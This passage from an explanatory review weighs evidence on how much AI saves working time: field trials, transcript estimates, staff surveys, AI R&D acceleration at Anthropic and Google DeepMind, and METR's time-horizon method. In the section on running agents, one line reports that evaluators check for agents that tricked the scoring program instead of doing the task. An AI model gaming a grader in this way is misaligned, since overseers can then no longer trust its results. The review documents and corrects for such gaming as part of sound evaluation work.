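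Other researchers measured how much developers at companies produced. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, developers with an AI coding tool submitted 26% more changes. If hours and the size of a change stayed the same, that would mean about 21% less time per change. But a developer who splits one change into three raises this count without doing more work. A field experiment by Gambacorta and colleagues, published in 2024, found a 55% increase in lines of code, a measure that also goes up when AI writes wordier programs. METR avoided this problem by having its developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

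Studies disagree on whether novices gain more from AI than experts. According to Becker and colleagues, studies of AI at work, including an experiment on legal analysis by Choi and Schwarcz, have tended to find larger benefits for less experienced people. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best. However, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites more recent evidence that the gains in software went mostly to experienced developers. Experience may matter more for directing an agent and judging its work than for accepting suggested lines of code.

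More recent trials cover work other than programming. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written requests into working prototypes. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. They gave three standard design tasks to 50 product designers and 50 product managers, some of whom had the tool. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time, and the managers gained more than the designers.

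Restricting the comparison to people who finished can undo the benefit of random assignment. If participants who struggled with the tool gave up, the remaining users look faster than typical users. If the tool enabled slower people to finish, their long times make the tool look less helpful. The 20% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a much smaller comparison among robotics developers, with two people per task in each condition. On the first of two days, developers with an AI agent finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, while those without one finished 9 of 12. On one task with a 30-minute limit, the two developers without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes, and both with the agent ran out of time. These attempts are too few to establish a general slowdown, but they show that newer agents can still slow developers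 down on specialised work.

The largest recent trial, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026), measured output over six months instead of time per task. Researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Over the six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers.

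One reason may be that social science papers often take longer than six months. Another is that saving time on analysis does little to shorten the writing, reading and waiting that surround it, as Amdahl's law would predict. The two groups also differed less in their use of AI than the design might suggest. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% in the control group. The gaps for data cleaning and robustness checks were 9 and 11 percentage points. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people a tool, which is likely to be much smaller than the effect of using it.

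The same study also followed researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than those who had not, which could be because the agents helped or because productive researchers adopt new tools early. The trial, which assigned access at random, found no such increase in papers, so at least part of the adopters' advantage may be unrelated to AI.

| Trial | Work | Result with AI |
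|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Set programming exercise | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Set programming task at Google | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more output |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own tasks | 18% less time |
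| METR, late 2025, new developers | Developers' own tasks | 4% less time |
| Stewart and colleagues, 2026 | Three set design tasks | About 20% less time among finishers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Social science research | 14% more projects started, no more papers |

### Quality and understanding

The trials differ in how they check that AI has not made the work worse. Peng and colleagues required the program to pass its tests. In METR's first trial, the projects' own reviewers applied their usual standards, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality between changes made with and without AI. The second trial was weaker here, because some developers said their code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

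In the robotics comparison, a team lead rated each solution for functionality, code quality and readability. Nobody finished one documentation task in time, so finishing times alone would have shown no difference between working with and without the agent. The ratings showed that both solutions written with the agent partly met the functional requirements, while both written without it failed to meet them.

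Lijo models the time that careless review only appears to save. In the model, a worker searches a draft for defects and believes the AI to be m times more reliable than it is, so the worker stops searching too early. This saves κ ln m minutes at first, where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, but the additional escaped errors add κ(m − 1) minutes later. The net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. If κ is ten minutes and the worker overrates the AI by a factor of three, stopping early saves 11 minutes, but the additional errors add 20. A trial that stops timing at hand-over would record the 11 minutes as time saved by AI.

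Some drawbacks of using AI may appear only when people return to the work. In the *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) experiment, people who used coding agents did a first programming task more accurately but understood the resulting code less well. When they then had to extend the code, they were no more accurate than people who had worked without an agent, though they still preferred the agents. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, similarly found lower comprehension scores among those with AI assistance, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing the task over.

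On the other hand, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. The findings are compatible, because AI may leave the author knowing less about the code without making the code itself worse. Developers new to a program have to learn it from scratch either way, whereas its author normally knows it already. The author's loss of knowledge would still matter for reviewed delegation, because a reviewer who does not understand the work will find it harder to spot errors.

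### The person behind every result

In METR's two developer trials, a person was responsible for the finished work with or without AI, so the AI's failures appeared only as extra working time. Very different systems could therefore produce the same 19% slowdown. If developers redid every failed draft by hand, the formula from the previous section gives this result both for a system that never succeeds and wastes 19% of the task time on each attempt, and for one that succeeds half the time but takes 69% of the task time to instruct and review.

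Becker and colleagues have preliminary evidence on agents working unaided in several of the same projects. Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often implemented the core of a task correctly but did not meet all the requirements, typically because they left out documentation or tests or broke the project's style rules. A project with strict standards would reject such a change, so the agents' end-to-end reliability was low even where most of the work was right. The developers, who used models of the same generation, were slower with AI, perhaps because finding what is missing from someone else's change takes up much of the time that its correct parts save.

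A trial could measure both time savings and end-to-end reliability by adding a third arm in which the agent works alone. The project's usual reviewers would judge the results without knowing who produced them, and the share they accept without changes would estimate the agent's reliability. The kinds of task and the standard of review would be the same as those used to measure the time saving. Recruitment should be no harder, since no developer would have to give up AI for this arm.

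## Time savings observed in companies and usage records

By early 2026, METR could no longer rely on randomised trials to measure the effect of coding agents, because too many developers refused to work without the agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated analysis of agent transcripts among the alternatives. Company records cover far more work than any trial, but they have no comparison group, so researchers must estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

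### Estimates from transcripts

METR (2026) calculated speedup factors for seven of its technical staff from 5,305 transcripts of their Claude Code use in January 2026. Each transcript records what the person typed and what the agent did in response. For the time without AI, METR used GPT-5 to estimate from shortened transcripts how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero minutes. For the time with AI, METR added up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Failed attempts therefore lower the speedup factor, because they add to the time with AI but not to the estimated time without it.

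The speedup factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, or time savings of 33% to 92%. METR treats them as soft upper limits on the real gain. When staff estimated the time for 34 of the transcripts, GPT-5's figures were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, and mostly too high. One reason is that GPT-5 estimated times for a generic engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. It also tended to count an agent's work as successful if the user left without complaining. Several staff members later estimated their own speedups over a few days, and every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts.

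People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one small sample, such work made up about 47% of the time one person's tasks were estimated to take without AI. Suppose that person spends two hours with an agent on work that would take eight hours by hand. The work appears to go four times faster and save six hours. But if they would have skipped 47% of those eight hours of work, they would have spent only 4.2 hours without AI. They therefore save 2.2 hours and get some extra output, which may still be useful.

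METR's method can overestimate or underestimate human time. A single short message counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading a long change without typing counts as zero. Underestimation matters more for delegated work, where the person may spend most of their time reading the result.

The person with the highest factor ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR suspects that running several agents at once increases the time saved, although the additional tasks may be less valuable.

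A time savings factor for AI-assisted tasks is of little use for estimating savings over the whole working day unless the share of time those tasks take is known. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with AI, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 20 hours, so the overall factor is 2.5. But if coding took half of an eight-hour day before AI, the same factor of 4 would shorten the day to five hours, an overall factor of 1.6.

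Anthropic had earlier applied a similar method to ordinary chats. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, it had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. The tasks averaged about 1.4 hours without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. The saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, but about 95% for compiling information from reports.

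Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a good result given that Claude was given only each task's title and description, though it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test covered only the time tasks take without AI. The estimate of time with AI leaves out anything people do after the conversation, including checking the answer. If a task that takes 84 minutes without AI takes 17 minutes in the chat and another 25 minutes of checking, the saving is 50%, not 80%.

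Anthropic acknowledges this gap and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings. It first estimated that existing models could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over a decade. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Anthropic later cut this estimate by more than two-fifths, to about 1.0 point, to allow for the reliability of the work.

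Epoch AI also used AI judges, which estimated how much human effort it would have taken to build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI treats the implied saving as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### Workers' own estimates

Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gains from AI have become very high. An earlier Anthropic document gave a median factor of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. By March 2026, the median in a company survey was 4, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that some estimates in informal staff polls in October were as high as 12. METR's broader survey of technical workers gave a median of only 1.4 to 2.

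The Anthropic figures come from different questions put to different groups, so they do not show that the speedup rose sixfold. METR gave the October polls little weight because staff had answered without much deliberation. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

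The developers in METR's first trial overstated their speedup factor by about half. Correcting a reported factor of 4 for the same proportional error would reduce it to about 2.7. Other people with better tools may be wrong by more or less, but only a much larger error would eliminate the saving.

### What eight times as much code implies

Code records do not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that coding used to take half of the working time and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest model,

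output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is coding's original share of working time. With β = 0.5, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work give √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

The result is about the same whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend the time they save on thinking and experiments. They then write eight times as much code in fewer hours, so AI must make each hour of coding more than eight times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller hourly speedup is enough to explain the increase in code. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another.

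| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Time spent coding afterwards | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the new code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. A rough estimate from METR's first trial is that it uses 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of total output falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times the old level. Some of the code may be barely useful, such as a viewer for task dependencies in a project, which METR staff built with AI and nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

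When researchers become more productive, a company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive.

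### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic as a whole was improving its models. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

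The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Different choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Benchmark tasks also have clear right answers, so a rising score may not mean equally fast progress on less well-defined work.

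The factor of 1.9 describes the pace of model improvement and does not translate directly into working time saved. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI is behind the acceleration, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than that factor. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power still grows at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, tripling the pace without more experiments takes nine times (3²) the labour.

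With less demanding assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses the current figure is around ten. This is close to the 12 that some Anthropic staff reported, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement could be a coincidence.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. However, METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025.

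Readers cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR accepts no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access.

The benchmark trend alone could have other explanations. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the public Epoch index also roughly doubled in 2024. This happened around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's pace also doubled only once, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained from the same technique later.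 In another comment, in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fits the AECI scores with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

Under either explanation, AI would account for less of the acceleration. METR argues against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and a lasting acceleration. METR's 80% applies to the current pace, so a change in training methods could still have started the acceleration. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to distinguish between these possibilities.

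Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

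None of this requires AI to do research without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause, AI can greatly speed up a company's work even while AI's end-to-end reliability on the most important tasks is still low.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

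Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The remaining 12% doesn't measure end-to-end reliability, because some of the changes people helped with might have succeeded without them, and the changes AI made alone may have been the easiest. Still, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over. An engineer who corrects an agent twice may write none of the code for a change that might have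 failed without those corrections.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This does not necessarily contradict the October report, because AI's contribution may have grown since then, or it may have kept progress steady as new ideas became harder to find. But a general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

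The contrast with Anthropic may also be smaller than it appears. The companies use different indexes, and the lowest of METR's estimates for Anthropic, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from a steady pace. Some of the difference may still be real, if Anthropic has better agents for this work or relies on them more.

### Two large rewrites

Some of the largest reported savings come from using agents to translate a whole program into another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought the project in 2025.

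No one timed a port by hand, but a rough comparison suggests a large saving. An engineer who translated 500 lines a day, which is fast for code that has to work, would need 1,070 working days. The port took eleven days, which is about 97 times faster. If fixing problems afterwards took ten times as long as the port, the whole job would still be almost nine times faster.

The supervisor could not have checked all the code by reading it, because reading 535,000 lines in 11 days would mean reading more than one line per second for 12 hours a day. Most of the checking therefore had to be automatic. A port is well suited to this because the new program should behave like the old one, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Bun's tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs, so they work on both versions. Rust's compiler, which translates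 the code into a form a computer can run, also rejects many memory errors that Zig's compiler allows.

When tests do most of the checking, an agent can make a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again many times without using much human time. Expert review limited the speedup in *GDPval*, and automatic tests remove most of that limit. The supervisor still has to set the rules for the translation, deal with problems the agent cannot solve, and decide when the new version is good enough to replace the old one. The new version can also pass every test and still behave differently from the old one in a situation nobody thought to test.

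GitHub's rewrite was larger and slower. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents per line. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team one or two years.

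The size of the saving depends on how much the supporting team did. If the old way needed five people for one to two years, it would have taken 17 to 34 times as much human working time as one engineer working alone for three and a half months. If colleagues contributed as much as two more full-time people, the factor would be about 6 to 11. The saving is large either way, but the time without AI is again one person's estimate, made after the project had succeeded.

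This rewrite also produced more than 10,000 lines of code per working day, far more than one engineer could comfortably review line by line. As with Bun, the new software could be checked against the old, and people remained responsible for the result. A new product has no earlier version to compare with, so people have to do more of the checking, and the time saving is likely to be smaller.

Companies might never have attempted such rewrites without AI, in which case the main benefit is a better program rather than years of saved labour. Successful projects are also more likely to be written up than abandoned ones. The two cases show that one engineer can now direct work that once required a team, but not how often such attempts fail.

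## Time horizons: the length of task an AI completes alone

To find out how often agents fail, evaluators have to let them work alone, with no engineer to correct their mistakes. METR has done this since 2025 and reports the results as time horizons, the task lengths at which it expects an agent to succeed at a given rate. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the measure because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score what a system could do in practice. A time horizon measures end-to-end reliability and accounts for task length.

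### Timing people and running agents

Before November 2026, METR's most recent suite was Time Horizon 1.1. Its 228 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to just under 30 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it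 had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Next, METR staff choose a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks. They then have the agent attempt every task in the suite, usually six to eight times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Each attempt either passes or fails. Staff also look for attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. According to METR, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

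### From success rates to a horizon

METR then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its success rate from the length of the task. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h₅₀, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success, meaning the expected number of successes per failure, by e^(−b).

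An 80% success rate means four successes per failure. The curve reaches that rate where b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ h₈₀) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore

h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/b).

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, this gives 16 × 2^(−2.31), or about 3.2 hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
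| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons. In this example, the 80% horizon would be 6.1 hours with a slope of 1 and under 1.5 hours with a slope of 0.4.

METR chooses the values of h₅₀ and b that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

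### The record up to Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The table gives METR's later estimates on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
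|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the others predate it. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Too few of the tasks were still hard enough to distinguish between strong models.

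Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It has doubled faster for more recent models: on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of starting date therefore greatly affects the estimated growth. In a year, the horizon would grow a little over threefold with a doubling time of seven months, sevenfold with 131 days and seventeenfold with 89 days.

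### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from TH2, a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them alongside other evidence on how well public models can do AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and tasks that are more open-ended.

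Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from the news site The Information. At that doubling rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

News reports compared the 3.6-month doubling time with one of four months for METR's original chart. Four months is close to METR's estimate for models released since 2023, but the original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months. The 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the old suite's doubling times of 131 and 89 days, so the new tasks give little reason to think the recent trend has slowed or sped up.

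The human times for the new tasks are probably less certain than those for the old ones, because METR has to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer. Having four people each do a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work and yields a single point on the chart. The new results also come from coding and similar work that a program can check, and METR found the same models weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

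### The gap between 50% and 80%

A model's 80% horizon is far shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's first measurement of GPT-5 gave 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The first figure is 5.5 times the second, which corresponds to a slope of just under 0.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates were 12 hours and about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten.

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is close to the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a year earlier. On tasks of about an hour, the success rate therefore took roughly a year to rise from 50% to 80%. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratios of 80% to 50% horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 would put its 80% horizon at roughly four to seven hours.

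How much this gap matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Suppose instructions and review take 10% of the time a person would need for the task, and a failed attempt is worthless. The agent with the 16-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 then saves 70% of the time on 3.2-hour tasks and 40% on 16-hour tasks. It breaks even when it succeeds once in ten attempts, which on the fitted curve happens at about 200 hours. No task in the old suite was close to that long, and reviewing such long work might take much more than 10% of the time. Still, people who review the output can save time by delegating tasks many times longer than the 80% horizon, while those who use it unchecked get a faulty result one time in five even on 3.2-hour tasks.

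### Common misreadings

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours; agents work faster. METR explains that this is largely because agents take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

METR's task times also come from contractors who are new to the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. METR thinks these times probably overstate how long the same work takes a professional who knows the background. If a fault takes a newcomer two hours to fix but a maintainer only half an hour, METR would count it as a two-hour task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes the maintainer half an hour. This may help explain why developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI on projects they knew well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, had a horizon of about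 an hour, measured by how long tasks take newcomers.

An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern is general. If attempts were independent and the fitted success rates were right, about 60% of AI-task pairs would produce all successes or all failures, by Nguyen and Fithian's estimate. The actual share was 83%.

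A second attempt helps less when an agent consistently fails some tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its expected success rate is 50% with one attempt per task and 58% with two, and more attempts can't raise it above 67%. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at every task, two attempts would give 75%.

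The same pattern helps a user who can tell in advance which tasks the agent handles well, because those tasks are much safer to delegate than its average success rate suggests. But a perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence that the agent handles a task well. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding six times in a row.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

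### How much the estimates depend on the method

In a March 2026 research note, METR examined how other reasonable choices would change its results, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. In one test, METR altered the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's actual results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The reason is that the curve has only two parameters, so failures on easy tasks affect its whole shape. When METR fits the curve, a failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand counts ten times as heavily as a failure at even odds. This weighting makes the curve flatter. A flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR removed the failures on easy tasks, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to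 more than two hours, and the ratio between the two horizons fell from ten to less than five.

METR had described a related effect in January. A model that gets better at tasks it passes only 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the two ends of the curve cannot change shape independently. METR said it had first included the 80% figure somewhat as an afterthought, to check the robustness of the main result.

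| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours | About 70 minutes |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes pass | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Private tasks with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes | 61 minutes |

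METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. Excluding the public tasks makes little difference to the 50% horizon for most models, but it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. The model had done exceptionally well on a few public tasks that involve optimising a program or a training run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the few it excelled at. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change an estimate.

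Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is imprecise. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon did not change in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. As a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%.

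METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and that it often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR moved from its first task suite to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. All the estimates for Opus 4.6 in the table lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last one only just does.

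### A re-estimate with a flexible curve

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without this assumption. They used item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability from the same answers. They converted human time into difficulty for an AI using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

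The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes are therefore about equally hard for an AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's two models predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's approach did, on all 12 scores they used. The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

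Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its scale in minutes and hours is misleading.

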